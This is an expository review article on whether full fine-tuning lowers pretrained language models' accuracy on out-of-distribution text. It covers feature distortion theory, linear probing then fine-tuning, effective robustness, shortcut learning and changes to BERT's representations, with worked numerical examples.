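# Whether full fine-tuning erodes the distribution robustness of pretrained language models

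## What does it mean for fine-tuning to erode robustness?

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on data for one task. In pretraining, which uses far more data, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a huge body of text, and so acquires general knowledge of vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. A firm that wants to sort customer reviews by sentiment will therefore usually fine-tune a pretrained model rather than train one from scratch, using thousands of labelled reviews to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. This usually works very well on further reviews of the same kind. But training on one narrow source of text might damage the model's ability to do the same task on text that looks different, an ability that pretraining on varied text had helped to provide.

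In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained language model from Google, on 30,000 Amazon product reviews labeled positive, negative or neutral. The model correctly labeled 90.94% of new Amazon reviews, but only 49.90% of tweets from SemEval, a recurring competition in language processing. Random guessing would give about 33%. The task was the same for both, but the writing differed. The tweets, for example, were only about a third as long as the reviews. Whether any of this drop should be attributed to fine-tuning depends on what the model is compared with, and researchers have used several comparisons that do not always give the same answer.

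### Features and the head

We can divide the model into two parts. Nearly all of its layers turn a text into a vector of numbers, the features, and the output layer, or head, turns the features into a prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as f(x) = v · g(x), where g(x) is the feature vector for an input x and v is the head, a list with one weight for each feature. With three sentiment labels there are three such lists, and the model predicts the label whose score, v · g(x), is highest. Pretraining supplies a good g but no v for sentiment, so the usual practice is to add a new head with random initial weights.

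Linear probing trains only this head and freezes every pretrained weight, so the features stay as pretraining left them. Full fine-tuning trains the head and all the pretrained weights together, starting from their pretrained values. If the feature vector has 1,000 entries, a head for three labels has about 3,000 weights, while the layers below it commonly have hundreds of millions or more. Full fine-tuning can therefore change the features to suit Amazon reviews, which is why it usually performs better than linear probing on those reviews, and also why people suspect it harms performance on other data.

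A researcher can also fine-tune a language model without adding a new head. The model already has one, which scores every word in its vocabulary, so the researcher can pose the sentiment task as a blank for the model to fill in, as Yuan and colleagues did with T5-large. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) caution in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that results from models with a random new head are not directly comparable with results from models that reuse the old one. The caution matters because, according to feature distortion, the main theory of how fine-tuning erodes robustness, the damage comes from training an unprepared head and the features at the same time.

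### Test text from another source

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a model's accuracy on new examples from the same source as its training data, here Amazon reviews. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on the same task with examples from a different source, here tweets. A source's distribution is the probability of each pair of a text and its correct label, and a distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that no model can cope with every shift, since the test data might not resemble the training data at all. OOD accuracy is therefore always measured on a particular other source, and a result for tweets may not hold for film reviews.

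Researchers commonly create distribution shifts for language models by splitting a single dataset by its metadata, or by pairing a training set with test sets that other people collected for the same task. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues used both methods in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). They divided Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, and they trained models on short film reviews by experts and tested them on long ones by amateurs. Pairing has since produced larger collections. *GLUE-X* (2022) has 15 out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for eight language tasks. Yuan and colleagues' BOSS benchmark covers five tasks, each with one training set and three OOD test sets.

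How benchmark builders pair training and test sets strongly affects how fragile models look. Yuan and colleagues wanted hard shifts, so they discarded test sets that resembled the training set in meaning and, among the rest, favoured those on which the trained model did worst. The T5-large model that scored 49.90% on tweets scored 92.69% on film reviews from IMDb, slightly better than on Amazon itself. BOSS leaves IMDb out and uses a different set of film reviews, on which the model scored 75.16%. Splits by metadata tend to produce milder shifts. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT, an early pretrained model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another in telephone transcripts, it scored 81.4% on those, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

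"Out-of-distribution" also means only that text differs from the fine-tuning data. A pretrained model's training data very probably included tweets, and Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes that pretraining covered both in-distribution and out-of-distribution text, since otherwise fine-tuning would have little robustness to erode. But if pretraining included the test examples themselves, a high score may reflect memorization. Yuan and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which of their datasets are new to large language models. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial languages whose distance from the training language is known exactly, but it therefore does not test models on text that people write.

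Robustness to adversarial edits is a separate property. An adversarial edit is a small change to an input, such as a swapped synonym or a planted typo, meant to flip the model's prediction while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists resistance to such attacks and OOD generalisation as different dimensions of robustness. Tweets differ from Amazon reviews, for example, but nobody wrote them to fool a classifier. The distinction is less clear in practice because BOSS includes some test sets that people or programs built to defeat existing models.

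### Three meanings of erosion

Part of the fall from 91% to 50% may occur because tweets are harder to label than reviews. To separate this difficulty from the effect of training on a different source, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use two measures. The source drop is the model's accuracy on its own source minus its accuracy on the new one. The target drop is the accuracy of a model trained on the new source minus the original model's accuracy there. Suppose that T5-large, trained on tweets, would score 60% on other tweets (an invented figure). Then about 31 of the 41 points lost would come from the difficulty of tweets, and about 10, the target drop, from having trained on reviews. Across more than 14,000 shifts, Calderon and colleagues found that a move to a harder source often explained a large source drop.

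Even the target drop does not single out full fine-tuning, because any method that learns the task from Amazon reviews could suffer it. To say that fine-tuning erodes robustness, one has to hold the test set fixed and change what was done to the model. The claim can then mean any of the following:

- OOD accuracy after full fine-tuning is lower than that of the same pretrained model before it.
- OOD accuracy after full fine-tuning is lower than after some other way of adapting the model, such as linear probing.
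- OOD accuracy after full fine-tuning is lower than one would expect from the model's ID accuracy.

The most literal reading of "erode" compares the fine-tuned model with the untuned one. Hwang and Cheung (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, report this kind of erosion in image models, and some of the models with the largest and most diverse pretraining lost the most after fine-tuning on small datasets. The comparison is harder to make with language models. An untuned model has no sentiment head, so it has to be prompted, and a weak model may do badly for reasons unrelated to robustness. T5-3B, a larger relative of T5-large, scored 34.27% on the tweets when Yuan and colleagues prompted it and 50.93% after they fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, so by this standard its robustness did not erode.

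Someone deciding how to use labelled data will care more about how full fine-tuning compares with other methods. Kumar and colleagues found that, averaged over ten shifts in image classification, full fine-tuning had an ID accuracy of 85% against 83% for linear probing, but an OOD accuracy of 59% against 66%. Both methods still beat training a model from scratch. Choosing full fine-tuning over linear probing therefore lowered OOD accuracy by seven points, which would be a loss even if the untuned model could not do the task at all.

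The comparison with expectation is the least obvious of the three. It compares a model's OOD accuracy with what its ID accuracy would predict, so a model can lose robustness in this sense even while its OOD accuracy rises. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed pretrained image models through fine-tuning and found that ID and OOD accuracy both rose. Partway through, the models did better on the shifted images than their ID accuracy would predict, but on some test sets that advantage was gone by the end.

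All three claims concern the task the model was trained on, whereas forgetting is the loss of other abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes forgetting as what happens when broader capabilities from pretraining degrade while performance on the target task improves. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) measured it through domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. The Amazon-trained model shows forgetting if it can no longer summarise a news story, and poor OOD accuracy if it misjudges the sentiment of tweets. The two problems may well share causes, and Hwang and Cheung use both terms for the losses they observe, but evidence of forgetting is not evidence of poor OOD accuracy, or vice versa.

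### Effective robustness

The idea of judging OOD accuracy against ID accuracy needs a rule for what to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, supplied one. They tested 204 models trained to classify the photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. The 78 models with no special training for robustness lay close to a single line, so that ID accuracy alone predicted OOD accuracy very well. Taori and colleagues then defined effective robustness as the height of a model above that line:

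effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the trend predicts from ID accuracy

Their reason was that a higher OOD accuracy often just reflects a better model overall. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy, but they would call the first more robust.

Some invented numbers show how the measure works for the sentiment task. Suppose that, over many models trained on Amazon reviews, accuracy on tweets follows the line OOD = 0.9 × ID − 12. Model A has an ID accuracy of 88 and an OOD accuracy of 68. The line predicts 0.9 × 88 − 12 = 67.2, so its effective robustness is 0.8 points. Model B has an ID accuracy of 84 and an OOD accuracy of 66. The line predicts 63.6, and its effective robustness is 2.4 points. Model B is the more robust by this measure, and it is also worse on tweets, by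 two points. Anyone who simply needed tweets labelled should pick model A. (Real studies usually fit the line after rescaling the accuracies, because a percentage cannot rise past 100 and a straight line on the raw figures would bend near the top.)

Taori and colleagues saw this difficulty and proposed a companion measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy with an intervention minus the OOD accuracy without it. If model B were model A with some protective change to its training, its relative robustness would be −2. They wanted a useful intervention to score above zero on both measures, and few of the models they tested did. They also used effective robustness to check whether resistance to adversarial edits carries over to naturally different images, and found essentially no correlation (−0.05).

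A figure for effective robustness means little unless ID and OOD accuracy follow a stable line across models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that models fell very close to a line on many image datasets, whatever the type of model, the amount of training data or the length of training. But on tissue slides from a new hospital, models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50% to 95%, and on wildlife photographs the pretrained models followed a different line from the models trained from scratch. In language, Yuan and colleagues saw a roughly straight trend for sentiment but a V-shaped one for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

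Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied the method to over 350 language models, using one training set of questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) and 15 test sets from other sources. Because they fitted the trend line to the fully fine-tuned models, those models have an effective robustness of about zero on average, and full fine-tuning can only appear less robust if some other method lies above the line. They also averaged over the 15 test sets, which gives a steadier figure but can hide large differences between them.

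Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned language models on natural language inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. At many points during training, they tested the models on seven other datasets and computed how far each score was above or below what ID accuracy predicted. These differences were positively correlated for some pairs of datasets and negatively correlated for others, and the direction for a given pair could change from one model to the next. Scoring above the prediction on one OOD test set is therefore weak evidence that a model will do so on another. Accuracy also varied widely across datasets. One of their models, OPT 30B, scored 86.0% on one OOD dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would have scored 50%.

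## Why might updating every weight lower accuracy on unfamiliar data?

A pretrained model usually has far more weights than there are training examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Settings that all give the right answers on the Amazon reviews in the training set can give different answers on tweets. The setting the model ends up with depends on its starting weights and the path training takes from there. By analyzing this path in a simple model, Kumar and colleagues proved that training a new head and the pretrained features together leads to settings that are wrong on unfamiliar inputs, even if the pretrained features were perfect for the task.

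### How training changes the features

The model is a linear version of v · g(x). An input x is a list of d numbers, a matrix B turns it into k features, and the output is a single number:

f(x) = v · Bx

The correct output for any input x, from any source, is v\* · B\*x, where B\* and v\* are the ideal features and head. Pretraining supplies features B₀ that are close to B\*. The head v starts at zero or at random values. Training then reduces the squared error on the training examples by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights change continuously.

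Consider one step on a single example x with the right answer y. Write e for the error, y − v · Bx, and η for the step size. Full fine-tuning then makes two changes at once:

change in v = 2η · e · Bx

change in B = 2η · e · v xᵀ

The second line implies that the features of another input u change by 2η · e · (x · u) · v. The factor x · u measures how much u overlaps with the training example. If the two are at right angles, the overlap is zero and the features of u do not change. Over the whole of training, features change only in directions within the span of the training examples (the directions they cover together). Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

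The two lines also show that the same error moves the head towards the current features and the features towards the current head. As a result, v vᵀ − B Bᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training, so the head cannot move far unless the features of the training inputs move too.

Distortion does harm because the model uses the same head for all inputs. Training fits that head to the changed features of familiar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs still have their old features, which the head does not fit.

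### An example with two numbers

Suppose a text consists of two numbers, one for praise worded as in product reviews and one for praise worded as in tweets. Both express the same thing, and pretraining has produced a single feature that combines them with the weights B₀ = (0.6, 0.8). The true head multiplies this feature by 2, so the right answer is 1.2 for a unit of review praise and 1.6 for a unit of tweet praise. The fine-tuning texts contain only review praise.

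Linear probing leaves the feature unchanged and fits only the head v. Solving v × 0.6 = 1.2 gives v = 2, so the prediction for tweet praise is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which is correct even though the model has never trained on a tweet.

Full fine-tuning starts with a head, v, of 0 and can also change the first feature weight, b₁. The second feature weight stays at 0.8 because no training text contains tweet praise. The coupling keeps v² − b₁² at its initial value, 0² − 0.6² = −0.36, and training stops when v × b₁ = 1.2. Both equations hold at about v = 1.017 and b₁ = 1.180. The model is then exactly right on reviews, but for tweet praise it predicts 1.017 × 0.8 = 0.81, about half of what it should. Training has nearly doubled the weight on review praise, so a head about half the proper size is enough for reviews but too small for tweets.

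In LP-FT, linear probing comes first and full fine-tuning starts from the probed head. Here that head is 2, the error on the training texts is already zero, and so nothing moves. The prediction for tweet praise stays at 1.6. Other starting points give other answers, all of them equally good on reviews:

| Starting head | Final head | Final b₁ | Prediction for tweet praise (right answer 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
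| 0 | 1.017 | 1.180 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 0.960 | 1.00 |
| 2 (from linear probing) | 2 | 0.6 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.967 | 0.404 | 2.37 |

A random head may also start with the wrong sign. If it starts at −1, training makes b₁ negative too, so the model gets the reviews right but predicts −1.00 for praise in tweets.

### The lower bound

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues extends this to any number of inputs and features. It gives a minimum for the OOD error of full fine-tuning. In the formula, L is the average squared error on OOD inputs at any moment of training:

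√L ≥ √σ(Σ) × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

- σ(Σ) measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least. It is large when they spread in every direction, including those that the training data lack.
- cos θ measures how well the pretrained features can be reached from outside the training data. θ is the largest angle between the directions that the features respond to and the directions at right angles to all training examples. In the example cos θ is 0.8, the weight on tweet praise. If it were zero, the theorem would not apply.
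- k is the number of features.
- φ is the alignment error of the starting head v₀, with φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|. It is zero if the head starts at v\*, and a random head almost always has a substantial one.
- ‖w\*‖ is the size of the correct overall rule, which combines B\* and v\*.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features, that is, their distance from the ideal ones.

For the example with a starting head of 0, φ is 4, ‖w\*‖ is 2 and ε is 0. If the OOD inputs vary equally in both directions, with σ(Σ) = 1, the bound is 0.8 × 4/9, or about 0.36. The actual error is 1.6 − 0.81 = 0.79. (The proof drops constant factors along the way, so the formula is a better guide to what matters than to the exact size of the error.)

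The minus sign before ε looks odd because it means that worse pretrained features weaken the bound. Kumar and colleagues explain that the error in the features and the error from fine-tuning could cancel out, which they think is unlikely but could not rule out. The theorem is informative only when the pretrained features are good, because a large enough ε pushes the bound below zero.

Stopping training earlier cannot fix this poor OOD accuracy, because the theorem's bound holds at every moment of training. Early stopping often helps an overfitted model, which did well on new data before it learned accidents of its training set. Here, the features outside the span of the training data do not change, so the model can be right there only if the head comes close to v\*. A head that started far from v\* can get that close only if the features inside the span change a lot, which makes the model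 wrong on inputs inside the span. In the example, the head would have to reach 2. By then b₁ would be about 2.09, and the model would predict 4.2 for review praise instead of 1.2. Training never gets that far, since it stops once the reviews are right. At every earlier moment the head is smaller, so the prediction for tweets is even worse than 0.81.

Kumar and colleagues' theory also predicts a trade-off between linear probing and full fine-tuning. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's out-of-distribution error becomes vanishingly small relative to that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning does better in distribution because it can correct slightly wrong features wherever it has training data, whereas linear probing trains only the head, which can't fully make up for them.

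They proved less about LP-FT. With perfect features it has no OOD error, but neither does linear probing, and the fine-tuning stage changes nothing. With imperfect features, which are what matter in practice, they could not prove an upper limit on its error. The argument that LP-FT should combine the strengths of both methods therefore extrapolates from the theory, and its support comes from experiments.

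### The experiments on images

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on pretrained image classifiers, which are deep and nonlinear. They trained on six datasets and tested on ten OOD sets. In one case they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art of the same objects. In another, Living-17, the category "bear" contained black bears and sloth bears in training but brown bears and polar bears in the test. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point using ID data only. The table adds LP-FT to the averages given in the previous section, in percent:

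| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The first two rows show the predicted trade-off, and LP-FT did better than either method on both averages. But the seven-point OOD gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing varies widely across datasets. It was 24 points for the models trained on sketches and about 18 on each of two ImageNet variants, one made of artistic renditions and the other of photographs chosen to be hard. On five other sets it was between 2 and 6 points, and on the remaining two, full fine-tuning did better. The sketch result also doesn't fit the trade-off cleanly, since full fine-tuning did worse than probing on new sketches too (84.5% against 89.4%).

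The two exceptions fit the theory. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are test sets designed to closely match the original data, so the shift is small. Full fine-tuning scored 92.3% on CIFAR-10.1 and 71.5% on ImageNetV2, compared with 82.7% and 69.7% for linear probing. Kumar and colleagues then tested the condition that the features must be good by using an older, lower-quality pretrained model on Living-17. With that model, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the OOD images and linear probing 66%. With the better model, full fine-tuning had scored 78% and linear probing 82%.

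They also tested the prediction about early stopping by using the OOD test data to choose each method's settings. Nobody could do this in a real application, but it shows the best accuracy each method could have achieved. The average for full fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Full fine-tuning overtook linear probing on one dataset, of satellite images from other continents (40.2% against 37.1%), so the prediction that no stopping point helps does not always hold in real networks.

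The measurements of the features are weaker evidence. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved farther, as predicted, in nine of the ten comparisons across datasets and methods. But in the linear theory, features outside the span of the training data do not move at all, while here the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. This may be because images of polar bears overlap heavily with images of black bears, but then only a small part of each image is unfamiliar in the theory's sense. An average distance also cannot show whether the movement was harmful.

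Changing the starting head tests the mechanism more directly. On Living-17, LP-FT moved the features by only 0.0011 for ID images and 0.0009 for OOD images, and it raised OOD accuracy from 77.8% to 82.6%. Other ways of protecting the features helped less. Using a learning rate ten times higher for the head than for the other layers raised OOD accuracy to 80.4%, and penalizing movement of the weights away from their pretrained values raised it to 80.0%. Better ID accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain from LP-FT. Kumar and colleagues compared models with the same ID accuracy of 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On photographs from another collection, STL, the LP-FT model scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned model 81.8%, so LP-FT had higher effective robustness, as described in the previous section.

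### When the features need to change

The theory treats changes to the features mainly as damage because it assumes the features are nearly ideal to begin with. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, dropped that assumption and asked how much the features should change. They wrote the change in an input's features at each training step as a sum over the training examples, where each term is the product of three factors. The first measures how strongly training on one example affects the features of another, like the overlap x · u above. The second is the direction set by the current head. The third, which they call energy, is the gap between the correct label and the model's current predicted probabilities. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives a similar expression for language models,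 in which the starting head multiplies the errors.

For example, an untrained head might give each of three sentiment labels a probability of one third. The gap between this prediction and the correct label, measured as Euclidean distance, is 0.82. If training the head raises the correct label to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, the gap falls to 0.12. Ren and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the average movement of the features is at most a constant times the average gap at the start of fine-tuning. The length of the head-training stage therefore affects how much the features change. Without head training, the gap is large and the features change in directions that are hard to predict, while very long head training leaves such a small gap that the features hardly change.

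One small experiment combined the features of one model with the head of another, using models whose heads had been trained for different lengths of time before full fine-tuning. Features from models with little or no head training did not work with the other models' heads, while features from models with longer head training mostly did. This is quite direct evidence that an unprepared head leads to a different kind of feature, not just a slightly shifted one.

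Long head training before fine-tuning can help or hurt, depending on how good the pretrained features are. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers for 102 kinds of flower, starting from several pretrained image models. With a model pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection, accuracy was 77.0% without head training, 84.9% after 200 passes of it, and 86.8% when they chose the number of passes on validation data. With a model pretrained only on CIFAR-10, which has no flowers, the figures were 60.7%, 44.0% and 63.7%. Long head training lowered that model's accuracy by 17 points because it left too little energy for learning the new features the task required. In all ten settings that they report, the chosen stopping point did better than both no head training and 200 passes, though often by less than a point. Running linear probing to the end, as the theory of LP-FT assumes, is therefore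 not always the best preparation, but these accuracies are on ordinary test data for each task and do not show that stopping early improves OOD accuracy.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, give a theoretical reason why linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) can fail. They note that most earlier theory concerns how fine-tuning reuses pretrained features, so they analysed a small nonlinear network that has all the features it needs except one. Linear probing makes up for the missing feature by putting the wrong head weights on the existing ones. LP-FT starts from those weights and does not reach zero test error. They prove that training the head and the features together works if the head learns much faster, in the limit infinitely faster. The head then adjusts continually while the new feature forms,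 and the old features stay in place. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the result concerns learning from few examples, not distribution shift. But it weakens the case for LP-FT as a general remedy and supports the common practice of giving the head a higher learning rate.

The relative size of the weights in different layers also matters. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita (2026) analysed a still simpler kind of linear network and found four regimes, which differ in how far fine-tuning can reuse old features and learn new ones. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allowed the network to do both. Whether full fine-tuning preserves useful features may therefore depend partly on the weights pretraining produced, as well as on the head.

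### Shortcuts as a second cause

Kumar and colleagues assume in their theory that one rule gives the right answer for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and they analyze only whether training preserves it. Real training data also contain shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training source but not elsewhere. For example, Amazon reviews that mention a refund are probably negative, but a tweet that mentions a tax refund may be cheerful. A model that relies on the word "refund" can fail on tweets even if its other features are intact.

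Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, examined this with images in two parts, like dominoes. One half was a photograph from CIFAR-10 and the other a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the correct label, but in most training images the digit matched it, with "2" for birds, say. Digits are much easier to recognise than birds, and neural networks tend to prefer simple features, a tendency known as simplicity bias. In the test, the photographs came from another collection and the digits were random, so a model that relied on the digits would do badly. The table gives the accuracies in percent:

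| Training images with a matching digit | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1 | 60.2 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 78.6 | 36.3 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 77.0 | 27.0 | 75.5 |

The fully fine-tuned model learned to use the digits and made little use of what it had learned about photographs in pretraining. It had not simply failed to learn, because it scored about 98% or more on new photographs when the digits still matched. Linear probing was much more robust to mismatched digits. LP-FT did best of the three methods when the digit was sometimes wrong in training, but slightly worse than linear probing when the digit was always or almost always right. In those cases, the small changes LP-FT could make to the features seem to have gone toward using the digit.

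Trivedi and colleagues have some evidence that distortion is not the whole problem, because two models differed in robustness even though their features had moved about equally far. They trained the head while slightly disturbing the features in ways chosen to upset its predictions, so that it could not depend on a few fragile cues. They then fine-tuned the whole model as in LP-FT. On CIFAR-10 this raised average OOD accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0%, while the similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned features stayed about the same (0.78 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means no change). The gain was negligible on their two other tasks, so the effect is real in the artificial domino images but less certain in ordinary ones.

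The same experiments reproduced only some of the original image results. On CIFAR-10, Trivedi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both of their OOD test sets, averaging 87.5% against 81.9%. One of those sets was STL, on which Kumar and colleagues had found linear probing ahead by 85.1% to 82.4%. Both teams used the same type of network with the same type of pretraining, so the outcome must depend on details of training. LP-FT was also sensitive to such details, and Trivedi and colleagues had to use very small learning rates and freeze some of the network's internal statistics to get good results from it. On the other two tasks, they confirmed that linear probing did much better, by 10 points on Living-17 and 35 points on the models trained on sketches. They suspect that the fully fine-tuned sketch model had learned shortcuts, because it fitted the training images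 well but did poorly even on new sketches.

### Which conditions does a language model meet?

According to the theory, full fine-tuning should do worse than linear probing on out-of-distribution data when the pretrained features are good, the shift is large and the head starts out badly aligned with the task. Language models do not always meet all three conditions.

Pretrained language models probably have good features for common tasks, since a model that saw both reviews and tweets in pretraining could learn that "works perfectly" and "obsessed with this" express the same attitude. Kumar and colleagues expected the out-of-distribution gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning to widen as pretraining improves. But informative features aren't always in a form that a linear head can use. In an earlier comparison that Kumar and colleagues mention, linear probing did worse than full fine-tuning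 on familiar text with BERT, but better with an older language model, ELMo. And a company that sorts complaints by its own categories may need a distinction that pretraining never taught. In such cases the features have to change, and the results of Ren and colleagues and of Boursier and Flammarion are more relevant than the original theorem.

Moving from product reviews to tweets looks like a large shift, and moving between restaurant reviews of different cuisines looks like a small one. In the theory, however, a shift is large if the test inputs contain directions that the training inputs do not, and there is no obvious way to count directions in text. A standard approximation treats each input to a deep network as a list with one entry per weight. By that count, 30,000 reviews cover only a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of directions available, so almost any new text is partly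 unfamiliar, including new Amazon reviews. Kumar and colleagues mention this approximation but leave extending their results to future work. The theory therefore cannot yet predict whether a particular shift in text is large enough for linear probing to outperform full fine-tuning.

Researchers can control the condition on the head. A new head with random weights is badly aligned, as the theorem requires. If the researcher instead keeps the old head and poses the task as a blank to fill in, the pretrained model may already tend to choose the right word. The initial errors are then small, so training has little reason to change the features. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) offers some support for this. With a meaningful prompt, fine-tuning often followed a path that could be predicted from the pretrained model alone by treating the effect of each weight as fixed,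 which would be surprising if the features were changing drastically. But an old head is not necessarily well aligned. T5-3B scored close to chance on the tweets when Yuan and colleagues prompted it without training, so for that task and prompt it would have started with large errors despite having no new head. If the theory is right, the damage from full fine-tuning should depend less on whether the head is new than on how well the model can do the task before fine-tuning.

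## Do language models show this distortion, and does training the head first prevent it?

Fine-tuning certainly changes a language model's features, and it would be of little use if it didn't, because a linear head on frozen features often classifies text poorly. It is harder to establish whether the features change more for familiar text than for unfamiliar text, as the theory describes, and whether the changes reduce accuracy. Many studies have measured the changes, but far fewer have also measured OOD accuracy.

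### What changes inside BERT

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared BERT's features before and after fine-tuning. Its methods included probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a property of a sentence, such as its grammar, from the features. Fine-tuning changed the features significantly, but the probes could still recover the linguistic information. The change was mostly in the layers nearest the output, although training BERT to parse sentences altered most of the model. Training it on SQuAD's questions or on natural language inference had a shallower effect.

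Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the features of sentences from other domains less. The linear theory predicts this pattern, and they took it as a sign that models could generalize better. But smaller changes to the features of unfamiliar text do harm only if the new head no longer suits the old features, and we cannot tell whether it does by comparing features alone.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examined the arrangement of the examples instead. Across five tasks, fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but otherwise largely kept the original layout. Because the changes were not arbitrary, drastic damage seems less likely, but the theory doesn't require it. In the previous section's two-number example, the feature still responded to both kinds of praise after fine-tuning, and the predictions for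 tweets were wrong only because one weight had nearly doubled.

A more pessimistic term, representational collapse, comes from *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020). It means that features become less general as a model is fine-tuned for one task. Their method adds random noise during training in a way that discourages changes to the features unless the task needs them. It matched or beat earlier methods of this type on language understanding and summarization, and the features stayed more general. These results are evidence about forgetting rather than OOD accuracy.

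*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes a more direct remedy, a penalty on the difference between the new features and the pretrained ones. The penalty ignores differences that a simple transformation can undo, and the researcher chooses the allowed transformations in advance. The paper also mentions earlier evidence that resetting BERT's top layers to random weights before fine-tuning improves results. If so, change may do the least harm in the top layers, where Merchant and colleagues saw most of it.

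Fine-tuning a model for another task might destroy information it has learned about grammar. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative, and continued long after it had overfitted. Throughout fine-tuning, they trained probes to reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences from BERT's features. The probes got worse as fine-tuning went on, but they did not collapse even after many passes of overfitting. Much of the fragility the paper describes was present before any fine-tuning. Replacing up to two words in a sentence with synonyms reduced the share of grammatical links that a probe could recover from the last layer of pretrained BERT by 16 points on average.

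Some indirect evidence suggests that losing grammatical information could affect accuracy. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) studied 25 pretrained models, most of which they had deliberately damaged by training them on scrambled text. Three probe scores, measured before fine-tuning, predicted a model's accuracy after fine-tuning with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of a baseline that used random numbers. Models that start with more linguistic information therefore tend to end up more accurate on familiar text. This doesn't establish that losing some of that information during fine-tuning makes a model less accurate, let alone on unfamiliar text.

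### Recognizing unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning clearly damages one ability related to distribution shift, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means telling whether a text comes from the same source as the training data. This is useful if a system should pass unfamiliar inputs to a person instead of guessing. A common method measures how far a text's feature vector lies from those of the training texts and flags the text if the distance is too large.

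Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tried this with RoBERTa, a model like BERT with more varied pretraining data. In one test, the familiar texts were long film reviews from IMDb and the unfamiliar ones were short sentences from SST-2. They set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar texts passed. With the pretrained features, 0.4% of the unfamiliar texts also passed, but after ordinary fine-tuning on IMDb, 62% did. Detection got worse with further passes over the training data, even as accuracy on familiar text rose.

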